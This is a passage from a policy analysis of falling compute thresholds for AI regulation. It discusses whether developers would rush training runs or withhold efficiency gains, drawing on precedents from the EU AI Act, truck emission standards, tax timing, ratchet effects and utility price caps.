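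A developer with a nearly finished model in July 2025 therefore had a reason to release it before the 2 August deadline. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the deadline, as Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) points out. Releasing it a week earlier would have given the company two years to comply. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its 3-series models around the start of December.

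A brief web search turned up no report of a developer bringing an EU release forward. This is weak evidence that none did, because firms have little reason to announce such a move. A better test would compare the number of EU releases in June and July 2025 with the numbers in the following months and in the same months of other years. But the numbers would be small. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide in April 2025. If most of them came out in the previous two years, that is little more than one a month, so a shift of two or three releases would be hard to distinguish from chance.

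The deadline also mattered less because, according to the European Commission, its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. The provider of a model released just after the deadline could not be fined during the first year, so the main advantage of releasing earlier was protection from fines during the following year, from August 2026 to August 2027. These fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

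Some developers do seem to have responded to the enforcement date by preparing the required paperwork. The Act requires a public summary of the data used to train each model. In its summary for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) gives 23 April 2026 as the date it placed the model on the EU market. The document is marked as version 1 and was last updated on 29 July, four days before enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries in the first week of August and judged that another 20 were missing, or about a third of those required, leaving aside models with the 2027 deadline.

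Release is the easiest stage of a model's development to move by a few days, and at least one leading developer did not move it. But the duties were easy to meet and the penalties were a year away, so the episode is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a ban, or to a threshold cut with immediate penalties.

PPC Land also reports that the Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run. A provider with a model on the market before the deadline might therefore hope to release improved versions on the same easier terms. OpenAI did not do this with GPT-5.5, which it describes as a new model, not a modification of an earlier one.

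### Buying chips before export controls

From 2022 to 2025, successive US rules restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A Chinese firm that expected a new rule had a strong reason to buy early, because it might not be able to buy later. Company accounts and customs data would show how much Chinese firms bought before each rule, but this comparison does not use them. The case can therefore help explain how stockpiling works, but not how large it was.

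A collapse in chip sales after a ban doesn't show that buyers only moved their purchases forward, even if sales rose beforehand, because the ban itself would have stopped later sales. To separate early buying from the effect of the ban, an analyst would need to estimate what the same firms would have bought without the rule, which is difficult in a market where demand was growing quickly. Official statistics may also miss some purchases. Mondaq (2026) refers to reports that diverted and smuggled American chips may be helping China's AI development.

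Firms also plan differently for chips and chipmaking equipment. A firm can install chips within months and use them for many training runs. Equipment goes into a factory that the firm has planned for years, so a large order before a rule takes effect may be part of an expansion that would have happened anyway. Neither purchase is the same as rushing a training run, but a developer with spare chips can finish a run sooner.

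Chip export rules did not always turn out as buyers expected. The US issued a broad rule on chip exports in January 2025, but the Trump administration then declined to enforce it, according to Mondaq. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of certain advanced chips to customers in mainland China. A buyer who had stockpiled against a permanent ban would have done so unnecessarily, but would still have had the chips. A developer that rushes a training run to beat a threshold cut that is then cancelled is left with a model trained on older algorithms.

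Some rules take effect without notice, as the US chip rule of November 2026 did on publication. Buyers then have to act on rumours, and early purchases are likely to be spread over a longer period. Such rules are closer to a reproduction-cost threshold, which can drop at any time, than to a fixed schedule.

### Trucks bought before emission standards

Truck sales give a better measure of how far buyers shift their purchases in response to a scheduled rule change. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised stricter limits on soot and nitrogen oxides from heavy truck engines, starting with model year 2007. Buyers had about six years' notice. The EPA expected a new truck to cost $3,230 more to buy in the early years and $4,600 more to run over its life. Industry analysts and manufacturers predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000 on vehicles that could cost well over $100,000.

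Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, studied monthly US sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest class, from 1991 to 2015. They predicted sales from economic output, oil prices, the year and the month, then looked for unexplained changes around the date of the new standard. In the seven months before it, buyers bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than predicted, or nearly a third of average monthly sales. In the seven months after it, they bought about 5,230 fewer a month than predicted. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins could not statistically distinguish the net effect from zero, which suggests that buyers bought trucks some months earlier but did not buy more overall.

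The estimate depends on the length of the window. With a window of five months on each side, the extra sales were about 2,250 trucks a month, or roughly 11,000 in total. With six months, they were about 7,380 a month, or roughly 44,000 in total. Oil prices were also changing fast at the time, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the two effects.

The study's timing is a bigger problem. The working paper treats the standard as taking effect in July 2007, so its main "before" period runs from December 2006 to June 2007. The trade press put the rush earlier. Smith and Lockridge wrote in *2007 Truck Market* (March 2007) that many buyers had already moved purchases from 2007 into 2006. Work Truck (2006) reported a forecast that North American production would reach 358,000 in 2006 and then fall by 42%. If the trade press was right, most of the study's "before" period came after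 the main rush.

Some of the symmetry between the rise and the fall may also come from the method. The model gives each calendar year its own average, so the unexplained sales within a year must add up to zero. If sales in the first half of 2007 were above that year's average, sales in the second half had to be below it. The evidence that buyers moved purchases is therefore stronger than the evidence that the net effect was zero.

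Other estimates of the rush are larger. The figure from NADA, a dealers' trade association, comes from a survey by economic consultants. The total in the first row comes from the published version of the academic study, *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018).

| Estimate for the 2007 standard | Extra trucks before | Fewer trucks after |
|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, seven months on each side | 31,164 | about 36,600 |
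| Industry analysts, reported by Smith and Lockridge | about 55,000 | not yet known in March 2007 |
| Survey cited by NADA | 104,077 in 2005 and 2006 | 149,272 in 2007 and 2008 |

The last row covers four years, including the start of a recession, so the standard is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Dealers also had an interest in showing that emission rules disrupted the market. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group on the other side of the debate, argues in *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic* that four studies of truck sales differed on both the size and timing of any rush to buy.

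The consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, and found no evidence of an effect on truck-manufacturing employment around the 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014 standards. This does not rule out a shift in sales, because a factory can handle a few busy months with overtime instead of hiring. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had considered light vehicles as a comparison group but rejected them because oil prices and the state of the economy probably affect the two markets differently.

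Not every standard caused a rush like the one before 2007. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that heavy truck production in the US and Canada rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before an earlier compliance date. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins place that date in 2002, but they found no similarly strong effect on sales in 1998, 2002 or 2010. They suggest that the 2007 standard was different because it cost the most and required technology that trucking firms did not know or trust. They also expected no rush before later fuel-efficiency standards, because the fuel savings would more than repay the higher price.

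### The truck standard of 2027

Truck buyers ordering ahead of the EPA's next limit on nitrogen oxides, for model year 2027, ran into a shortage of production capacity. The forecasting firm FTR (2026) reported that North American Class 8 truck orders were 111% higher in January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and that the increase over the full order season, from September 2025 to August 2026, was 39%. By August, manufacturers had probably filled most of their remaining production slots for engines without a surcharge. Fisher (2026), in *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out*, also reported that early buying had reached its limit, which left late buyers unable to get a truck in time.

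There is disagreement about whether this was much of a rush. Fleet Maintenance's *As EPA27 approaches, fleets still fighting through regulatory fog* (2026) reported in August that the expected rush had "fizzled out" because freight markets were weak and the EPA was still revising parts of the rule. Manufacturers built eight specialised trucks about four weeks after one consultant ordered them in late June, which does not suggest a long queue. The order figures suggest a larger rush, but they are measured against a weak 2025 and also reflect a need to replace old trucks.

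Orders had recovered by November. In September, FTR counted 21,300 orders, 3% more than a year earlier, while the research firm ACT counted 18,700, 9.5% fewer, according to *Class 8 preliminary net orders up in September* (2026). Guthrie (2026) reported in *FTR* that orders jumped to 50,100 in November after a poor October. De Lombaerde (2026), in *Class 8 truck orders soar after October swoon*, attributed the recovery to strong freight rates and pent-up demand. Part of the earlier surge was therefore probably demand that the rule did not create. Orders come months before deliveries, so sales in 2027 will give clearer evidence of the rule's effect.

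The EPA may have reduced the incentive to buy early. In July 2026 it proposed letting manufacturers keep selling engines that exceed the new limit if they paid a penalty. FTR estimated that the penalty option would add $6,000 to $7,000 to the price of a truck, compared with $8,000 to $12,000 for a fully compliant engine. If the EPA adopts the proposal, buyers who wait can choose the cheaper option, so buying early would save less.

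### Share options before the 1993 tax rise

Bill Clinton won the US presidential election in November 1992 after promising to raise taxes on high incomes. In 1993 Congress raised the top marginal rate from 31% to 39.6% on income above $250,000. Austan Goolsbee's *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?* (2000) used 1991–1995 pay data on several thousand corporate executives to test whether they responded by earning less or only by changing when they took their income.

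Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* summarises the raw figures, in which the executives' average taxable income rose by $242,000, or 27%, from 1991 to 1992. It fell by $179,000, or almost 16%, in 1993, which left it $63,000 above its 1991 level. Most of the change came from share options, which let executives choose when to buy company shares at a set price. Michael Eisner, the head of Disney, cashed in options worth almost $200 million on 30 November 1992, less than four weeks after the election, and none in 1993.

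Almost all of the response was a shift in timing. Goolsbee measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in taxable income for each 1% change in the share of an extra dollar that the taxpayer keeps. The tax increase reduced that share from 69 cents to 60.4 cents, or by about 12.5%, counting only federal income tax. The short-run elasticity was above 1, which implies that taxable income fell by more than 12.5%. After one year the elasticity was at most 0.4 and probably close to zero, which implies a fall of no more than 5%.

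The type of income mattered a great deal. Salaries and bonuses hardly responded, and executives without options were one-sixth as responsive as those with them. An executive could exercise an option in a day, without doing any extra work first.

Hall and Liebman's *The Taxation of Executive Compensation* reproduced the result for 1993 but found no such shift around other tax reforms. The truck studies are also mixed, with a clear rush before one standard and weaker or disputed ones before others. Both cases became well known because the response was large, so they probably overstate the typical response to a deadline.

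### What carries over to a training run

A developer with a finished model, like an executive with stock options, can act quickly, releasing the model within days if it is willing to cut short the remaining tests. A rule that applies the old threshold to models released before the cut could therefore cause a rush of releases in the final weeks, if the penalty is large enough to matter. GPT-5's release date suggests that the EU's penalty was too small to have this effect.

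A run that still needs weeks or months of computation is more like a truck order. The buyer already wants the truck, but can only get it early if the manufacturer has a free slot. To start a run early, a developer needs enough chips, a prepared dataset and staff who are not busy with another project. A large developer can take chips away from research experiments or from serving customers, giving up whatever that work would have earned. It has less room to speed up data preparation or the small test runs that guide the design of a large one. In the truck study, the effect showed up within four to eight months on either side of the date. A shift of weeks or a few months seems plausible for training runs that were already close to starting, but this is a judgement by analogy, not a measurement.

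Truck buyers knew about the 2007 standard for six years, yet the estimates place the rush in the final two years before it took effect, at most. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's model, buyers prefer to wait until just before the deadline because a truck bought earlier earns less over its life under the new rule. The rushing formula gives AI developers a similar reason to wait, since algorithms improve. Truck manufacturers, by contrast, need years to prepare, and according to Fleet Maintenance they have invested billions of dollars in engines that meet the 2027 limit. A long fixed schedule would similarly give AI developers time to order chips and build data centres before a cut. But most of them would want that capacity anyway, so it would be hard to attribute any of it to the threshold.

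The amount at stake also differs. The predicted price increase for a $100,000 truck was between 3% and 10%, while The Future Society's estimates of compliance costs for AI models were all below 2% of the investment. Developers would therefore probably respond less strongly than truck buyers did if a threshold only triggered paperwork. They might respond more strongly to a ban, because a truck buyer could always pay more for a compliant truck, while a developer under a ban could not train the larger model at any price.

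The small number of developers makes any prediction less certain. The truck figures combine thousands of purchases, and the tax study covers thousands of people. Even in the tax study, Eisner alone accounted for more than 2% of the fall in taxable income among the million highest-income taxpayers in 1993. If a handful of firms train most of the largest models, one firm's decision could account for most of the extra computation before a cut. A regulator could then see a large rush before one cut and none before the next.

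### Moved runs and extra runs

A regulator could try to separate moved runs from extra ones by adding up the training compute that developers use in the months before and after a cut. If a December surge is followed by an equally large shortfall in the spring, developers have moved their runs. If the total is higher than expected, some runs may be extra. But compute for the largest runs is growing quickly, so the regulator would need a good estimate of normal growth. A shortfall could also occur because developers train smaller models in response to the lower threshold.

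Developers have more reason to add a training run before a rule change than fleets have to buy an extra truck. A fleet that buys a truck in December doesn't need to buy it again in March, but a developer could train a model just below the old threshold in December and still train another in the spring with better algorithms. If the developer has no spare chips, the December run will displace experiments or customer services. If it does, the threshold cut could lead it to train a model it would not otherwise have trained.

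A change in timing alone can do harm. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins estimated that the 31,164 trucks bought early would cause up to $118 million in environmental damage over their lifetimes, although total truck sales hardly changed. The trucks bought early kept their older engines for as long as they stayed on the road. Under permanent grandfathering, a model brought forward from February to December would likewise stay outside the rule for as long as anyone used it.

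In a summary of the study, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in new standards or giving credit for early compliance. For a compute threshold, phasing in would mean smaller, more frequent cuts, which would reduce rushing. A developer that accepted the duties for a model before it had to could receive credit, perhaps as a longer deadline for its next model. The regulator would have to keep the credit small, because a large one could let the developer avoid more duties later than it had accepted early.

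## Withholding efficiency gains

Hiding an efficiency gain can keep the threshold higher under a re-estimated index or a reproduction-cost threshold, but not under a fixed schedule. Economists first noticed this kind of problem in Soviet factories.

### The ratchet effect

When a Soviet factory met or beat its plan, planners raised its target for later years. This gave the manager less reason to make an effort in the current year, as Bhaskar notes in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models how such a factory weighs a higher reward for good performance now against higher targets later. The resulting underperformance is called the ratchet effect.

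Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, worked out when a firm will hide its ability. In their model, a planner pays a firm for its output in each of two periods. The firm's productivity is either high or low, and only the firm knows which. The planner chooses a payment scheme for the first period, observes the output and then chooses a scheme for the second.

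A planner who knows that the firm is productive can set payments that just cover its costs. A planner who thinks the firm may be unproductive has to pay more to keep it operating, and a productive firm makes a profit at that rate. The productive firm can therefore imitate an unproductive one in the first period, giving up some profit, so that it earns more in the second. It hides its productivity for certain if

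C ≤ δ × π(v)

C is the profit the firm gives up in the first period by producing less, δ is the weight it puts on the second period, and π(v) is its second-period profit if the planner still assigns the original probability, v, to the firm being unproductive. That profit is π(1) if the planner is certain that a low-output firm is unproductive. The firm reveals its productivity if C is at least δ × π(1), and hides it some of the time if C is between δ × π(v) and δ × π(1).

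Freixas and colleagues assume that the planner can't commit in advance to how it will revise the scheme. They show that a planner who could commit would do at least as well as one who couldn't, but list reasons planners rarely commit. A promise may not be credible, a new planner may not feel bound by it, and new information may make the old plan look wrong. A re-estimated index commits the regulator to a formula, but that formula is a ratchet because it turns every measured gain into a lower threshold.

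In experiments, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval also found substantial ratchet effects when workers had no alternative employer, but competition for workers nearly eliminated the effect (*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, 2011). Workers who can leave have less reason to hide how productive they are. AI developers compete for customers and staff, but they can't switch regulators without giving up a market, so this protection carries over only weakly.

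### A developer with a twofold gain

Suppose a threshold stands at 10^26 FLOP in year 1, and the regulator will set the year 2 threshold by dividing that number by measured progress. At the start of year 1, one developer finds a method that halves the compute needed for a given capability, and nobody else makes any progress. If the developer discloses the gain, the threshold falls to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in year 2.

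A gain of this size is plausible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing in 2025 that every frontier AI company regularly finds such improvements. He put many of them at about 1.2-fold, some at about twofold and a few at about tenfold.

The developer can disclose the method, use it in secret or set it aside until after the review. The last two columns show the effective compute of the developer's largest uncovered run, measured relative to its earlier methods.

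| Choice in year 1 | Threshold in year 2 (FLOP) | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| Use in secret | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Put aside until year 2 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |

Secret use is at least as good as disclosure in both years. Let V be the value to the developer of the extra uncovered compute in year 2, and D the net benefit of disclosure in year 1. D includes the reputation, recruits and customers gained from publishing, minus the loss from helping rivals. The developer withholds the method if δV is greater than D. If rivals would gain a lot from the method, D is negative and the developer would withhold it even without a threshold.

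A developer can use an efficiency gain secretly only if the regulator lacks good data. A regulator that knows how much compute went into a model and can test the model will notice when a run of 10^26 FLOP produces the capability expected from 2 × 10^26. It can then measure the gain without learning the method. The developer can hide the gain only by not using it, which means giving up a year of better models for a better position the next year. This is a poor trade if the two years are worth the same, although it may suit a developer whose next large run falls after the review. Reliable figures for compute and performance would therefore do more to prevent withholding than a duty to describe methods.

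### Who benefits from a higher threshold

The example leaves out the other developers, who also benefit when the threshold stays high. Suppose five developers would each gain €10 million from avoiding a cut, and one of them has a new method and would lose €30 million by hiding it. The group's total gain of €50 million would exceed that loss, but the developer with the method would gain only €10 million, so it discloses. The five could agree to share the cost, but they would need to trust each other with their methods, and competition authorities might object.

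A single developer that withholds a gain may also have little effect on measured progress. If the regulator takes a geometric average across ten developers, hiding a twofold gain at one of them reduces measured progress by a factor of 2^(1/10), or about 7%. If the regulator instead tracks the most efficient method it knows of, hiding the gain reduces measured progress by the full factor of two, but only until someone else publishes the same idea. If four rivals each have an independent 30% chance of publishing it before the review, the chance that none of them does is about one in four.

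Outsiders have enough compute to find many ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in the initial training of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, so a university could have found these. But among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and testing an idea at full scale can take much more compute than finding it. Large developers may therefore be able to keep future gains to themselves for longer.

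A leading developer may want the threshold to fall, because a cut adds little to its own burden but can bring smaller rivals under the rule for the first time. It could show the regulator that it had matched an older model's performance with half the compute, while keeping the method secret. Its rivals would then face a lower threshold without having the technique that justified it.

Under a ban, however, a secret method becomes the leader's main advantage over rivals limited to the same amount of compute. Disclosing the method would give away that advantage and lower the limit. The motive to withhold is therefore strongest under a ban, and probably weak where the threshold only triggers paperwork.

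### What laboratories disclose

Developers became more secretive in 2025 even though no falling threshold encouraged them to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, and training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The averages aren't directly comparable, because the index changed many of its indicators and added new companies that year. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

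The same pattern holds for the largest models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. It also says that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google published its report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the company about the delay.

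Without these figures, outsiders can't directly apply either of the usual methods of calculating training compute. Stanford HAI notes that outsiders can still estimate it, but the results can be very rough. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some observers suggested 10^27 FLOP for one xAI training run, while others put it closer to 10^26. Outsiders can't detect a twofold gain with an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

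Information about whole companies is sometimes better. Epoch AI worked out what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on compute for research and development by using documents from their January 2026 share listings in Hong Kong. Most leading American developers have published nothing similar. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated how much compute frontier developers have, but described the figures as more tentative than its standard data. A company's total also reveals little about any one model. Epoch AI earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs.

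Estimates of algorithmic progress have the same gaps. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on compute used after the main training run to establish a trend. One of its studies also assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms and data at any given time, so a private lead can't appear in the results, however large.

A regulator may have information that the public lacks. The EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and provide these records to the Commission's AI Office on request. An index could use them without making companies publish them, as long as the regulator also tested the models and checked the figures against chip use.

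A regulator would struggle to prove that a developer had kept quiet because of the threshold. The company could always answer that it was protecting a trade secret, and point to its secrecy before the index began. The timing of disclosures would be better evidence. If developers published efficiency gains evenly through the year before the index began, but afterwards published most of them in the weeks following each review, the threshold would be the likely cause. A change in what a company published would also be evidence, if it kept describing its safety tests and architecture but stopped reporting anything that revealed how much compute it had saved.

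### DeepSeek's published methods

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did the opposite when it released the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, along with a long technical report. Barnett was able to identify 17 training innovations in the model, five of which DeepSeek had developed itself. He warns that developers are more likely to cite their own work, which may inflate that share. DeepSeek took most of the 17 from research that others had published, so it has benefited from disclosure as well as contributing to it.

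One of the main sources of efficiency is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that this design improves efficiency about twofold, and perhaps threefold in DeepSeek's more refined version. These are rough guesses by a writer who disclaims expertise in training language models. On these estimates, a regulator might have credited DeepSeek's disclosure with a gain of anywhere from 1.5 times, if it counted only the refinements, to 3 times, if it counted the whole design.

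DeepSeek also published the figures needed to calculate the model's training compute. About 37 billion parameters are active for each token, and the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. If that threshold had been indexed to efficiency gains and the regulator had credited a threefold gain, it would have fallen to 3.3 × 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate in MIRI's draft agreement, would then have exceeded it. If the regulator had credited only a 1.5-fold gain, the threshold would have been 6.7 × 10^24 and R1 would not have been covered.

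With an index, then, publishing could have brought DeepSeek's own next model under the rule. DeepSeek didn't have that reason to hold back at the time, so we can't tell from its decision what it would do under an index. Still, the decision shows that a developer can find it worthwhile to publish methods its rivals can use. A newcomer may gain more from attention, recruits and outside developers who build on its models than it loses by helping competitors. DeepSeek also didn't disclose everything, since Wan and colleagues grouped it with Meta and Alibaba as relatively opaque, with an average score of 30.

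DeepSeek's disclosure raises another difficulty for an index. Barnett's catalogue leaves out whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use privately, so nobody outside those companies knows whether they already had similar methods. A regulator relying on published evidence therefore couldn't have known whether a threshold cut based on DeepSeek's report was timely or came after those companies already had such methods.

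### Price caps and the timing of savings

Price regulation offers the closest precedent for a threshold that falls with measured productivity. Since the 1980s, regulators in Britain and elsewhere have capped the prices of telephone, energy and water companies with a formula of this kind:

next year's price = this year's price × (1 + inflation − X)

X is the yearly productivity gain that the regulator expects. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission drew on measured productivity growth to choose X for large telephone companies. A company that cuts its costs faster than X keeps the difference as profit until the next review, often after five years. The regulator then resets the cap using the company's recent costs. Freixas and colleagues mention another example of the ratchet effect, in which a regulator keeps lowering the price of an efficient regulated firm.

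The review gives companies a reason to delay savings late in a period. Suppose a company can permanently save £10 million a year. If it starts at the beginning of a five-year period, it keeps £50 million before the regulator passes the saving on to customers, but if it starts at the beginning of the fifth year, it keeps only £10 million. By waiting until just after the review, it would lose that £10 million but keep £50 million over the next period.

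An annual index creates the same problem over a shorter period. A developer that finds a better method eleven months after a review can use it at once and have one month before the regulator adjusts the threshold, or wait a month and have a full year. Waiting ten months makes less sense, because competitors would probably catch up in that time. The regulator should therefore expect developers to withhold new methods in the weeks before each review, even if it has perfect data on every released model.

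A British case shows how much a regulator can miss. In August 1994 the electricity regulator, Stephen Littlechild, set new five-year price caps for the regional distribution companies. That winter one of them, Northern Electric, fought a takeover bid by promising its shareholders about £5 a share. The offer suggested that the caps left the company far more money than Littlechild had allowed for, and in 1995 he reopened the review and tightened them. This doesn't prove that Northern Electric deliberately hid savings, but the information came out because the company needed to impress its shareholders, much as MiniMax and Z.ai revealed their compute spending to sell shares.

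### Letting developers keep a gain

Regulators have tried to remove the reason to wait by letting companies keep each saving for a fixed period, regardless of when they make it. At its 1999 review, Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, let companies keep savings in operating costs for five years, even if a review fell in between. Australia's energy regulator runs a similar scheme for electricity and gas networks. In the example above, the company would keep £50 million whether it acted in the first year or the fifth. It is hard to tell how much these schemes changed behaviour, because regulators introduced them alongside other reforms and companies' costs also change for unrelated reasons.

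Private employers have dealt with the same problem. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, pays many workers by the piece and is known for not cutting the rate when they learn to work faster. Workers can trust the company on this because it has kept to the practice for decades. A new AI regulator would have no such record, and Littlechild's decision to reopen his review shows how hard it is to keep a promise that has come to look too generous. The larger the efficiency gain a developer disclosed, the more pressure the regulator would face to lower the threshold immediately.

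The simplest version for a compute threshold would delay the effect of every disclosed gain by, say, twelve months. But the whole industry would benefit from the delay, so the developer that disclosed the gain would receive no special reward. A better-targeted rule would keep the old threshold for that developer alone. In the two-period example, the developer could use up to 10^26 FLOP to train a model for another year without being covered, while everyone else faced a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

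That reward would be generous enough to encourage disclosure, but it would exempt the developer best able to take advantage of the old threshold. A water company that keeps a saving for five years costs its customers some money, whereas this developer can train an uncovered model with an effective compute of 2 × 10^26, twice the level at which the rule should begin to apply. The regulator could offer a different reward, such as a cash prize or a longer deadline for a routine report, and apply the lower threshold to everyone.

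It could also make disclosure less damaging to developers by letting them report gains in confidence. A developer would then lose nothing to its rivals, so its only remaining reason for secrecy would be the effect on the threshold. But confidentiality would be imperfect in an industry with few large developers. If the threshold suddenly halved, rivals could guess that somebody had found a twofold gain, and they would face the lower threshold before they had the method.

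### Setting each developer's threshold from the others

In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed "yardstick competition", in which a regulator sets each firm's price from the average cost of similar firms elsewhere. A firm's own costs don't affect its price, so a firm that cuts them keeps the whole saving and gains nothing by hiding it. The method works only if the firms are alike or the regulator can measure their differences and allow for them, and it fails if the firms agree to keep their costs high.

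Shleifer pointed to the American health programme Medicare, which in 1983 began to pay hospitals a fixed amount for each type of case instead of reimbursing their actual costs. Hospitals shortened patients' stays, as the theory predicts, but they also learned to record cases in categories that paid more. Ofwat has long compared water companies when it sets their prices. Mergers reduce the number of companies it can compare, so British law subjects large water mergers to special scrutiny. Evidence from inside firms is also encouraging. IESE, a Spanish business school, describes research in which managers reduced ratcheting by basing targets on results at other branches and competitors as well as a team's own past performance.

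Applied to an index, a yardstick would divide each developer's threshold by the progress measured at the others:

T(new, developer i) = T(old) / average progress of all developers except i

Suppose four developers start with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and each developer's threshold falls by the geometric average of its rivals' efficiency gains. Over a year, three of them improve their efficiency threefold and the fourth improves sixfold. The fourth developer's threshold falls by a factor of 3, to 3.3 × 10^25. The other three thresholds fall by a factor of about 3.8, the geometric average of 3, 3 and 6, to 2.6 × 10^25. If the fourth developer had reported only a threefold gain, its own threshold would have been the same and its rivals' thresholds would have been higher, so it now has a reason to disclose the full gain.

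In a safety rule, however, a yardstick has the perverse effect of giving the most efficient developer the highest threshold. That developer can train an uncovered model with an effective compute of 2 × 10^26, while the limit for the others is about 8 × 10^25. Utility regulators want to reward the most efficient firm, but a regulator that wants to cover every model above a certain capability needs the most efficient developer to have the lowest threshold in FLOP. A developer could also exaggerate its progress to push down its rivals' thresholds.

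The regulator could avoid setting a different threshold for each firm by basing a single threshold on the median developer. In the example, the median gain is threefold whether or not the fourth developer discloses, so that developer has no reason to hide its gain. But its uncovered runs could still reach an effective compute of 2 × 10^26. The regulator would have to start from a lower threshold to allow for the gap between the median developer and the best one. It could estimate that gap only from information that the best developer may prefer to withhold.

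## Lobbying over the inputs to an index

A regulator with complete records from every developer would still have to turn them into a single figure for the year's progress, and researchers disagree widely about how to do that. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. After one year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^25 under the lowest estimate and 1.7 × 10^24 under the highest, a twentyfold difference. A developer that wants a high threshold can therefore argue for a respectable method that gives a low figure, without hiding or falsifying anything.

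### The main estimates

The figure of 3 a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard collections of text, then fitted an equation in which each parameter and each token of training data becomes more effective at a constant exponential rate. After testing about 90 versions of the equation, they found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Even rounding 2.7 up to 3 lowers the one-year threshold from 3.7 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^25.

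The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study. But that study's data end in 2023, and its estimate leaves out anything developers do to a model after its main training run. Epoch AI reports that the confidence interval widened to 1.5–64 when researchers recalculated it with updated data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale, and related a model's capability to its training compute:

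capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from each proportional increase in compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated k as 0.168 and Δb as 0.297, which gives a factor of about 6. Their range for this factor was wide, from 1 to 50, mainly because they could estimate k from only three families of models.

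The highest figures come from December 2025 work by Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. He measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls for later developers. For each of several capability levels, he found the models that had reached it with the least compute at the time and fitted a trend line to them. The median rate across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average gave about 60×. Epoch AI points out that one level gave a rate of 30,000× a year, which raises an average much more than a median. Scher's best guess was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

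| What the estimate measures | Models from | Progress a year | Threshold after one year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to predict text equally well | 2012–2023 | about 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Compute to reach the same combined test score | mostly 2023–2025 | about 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Catch-up progress, median | 2023–2025 | 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Catch-up progress, weighted average | 2023–2025 | about 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

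The choice would decide which models the rule covers. A threshold of 3.3 × 10^25 would barely cover a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, and would be ten times too high to cover DeepSeek-V3. A threshold of 1.7 × 10^24 would cover both.

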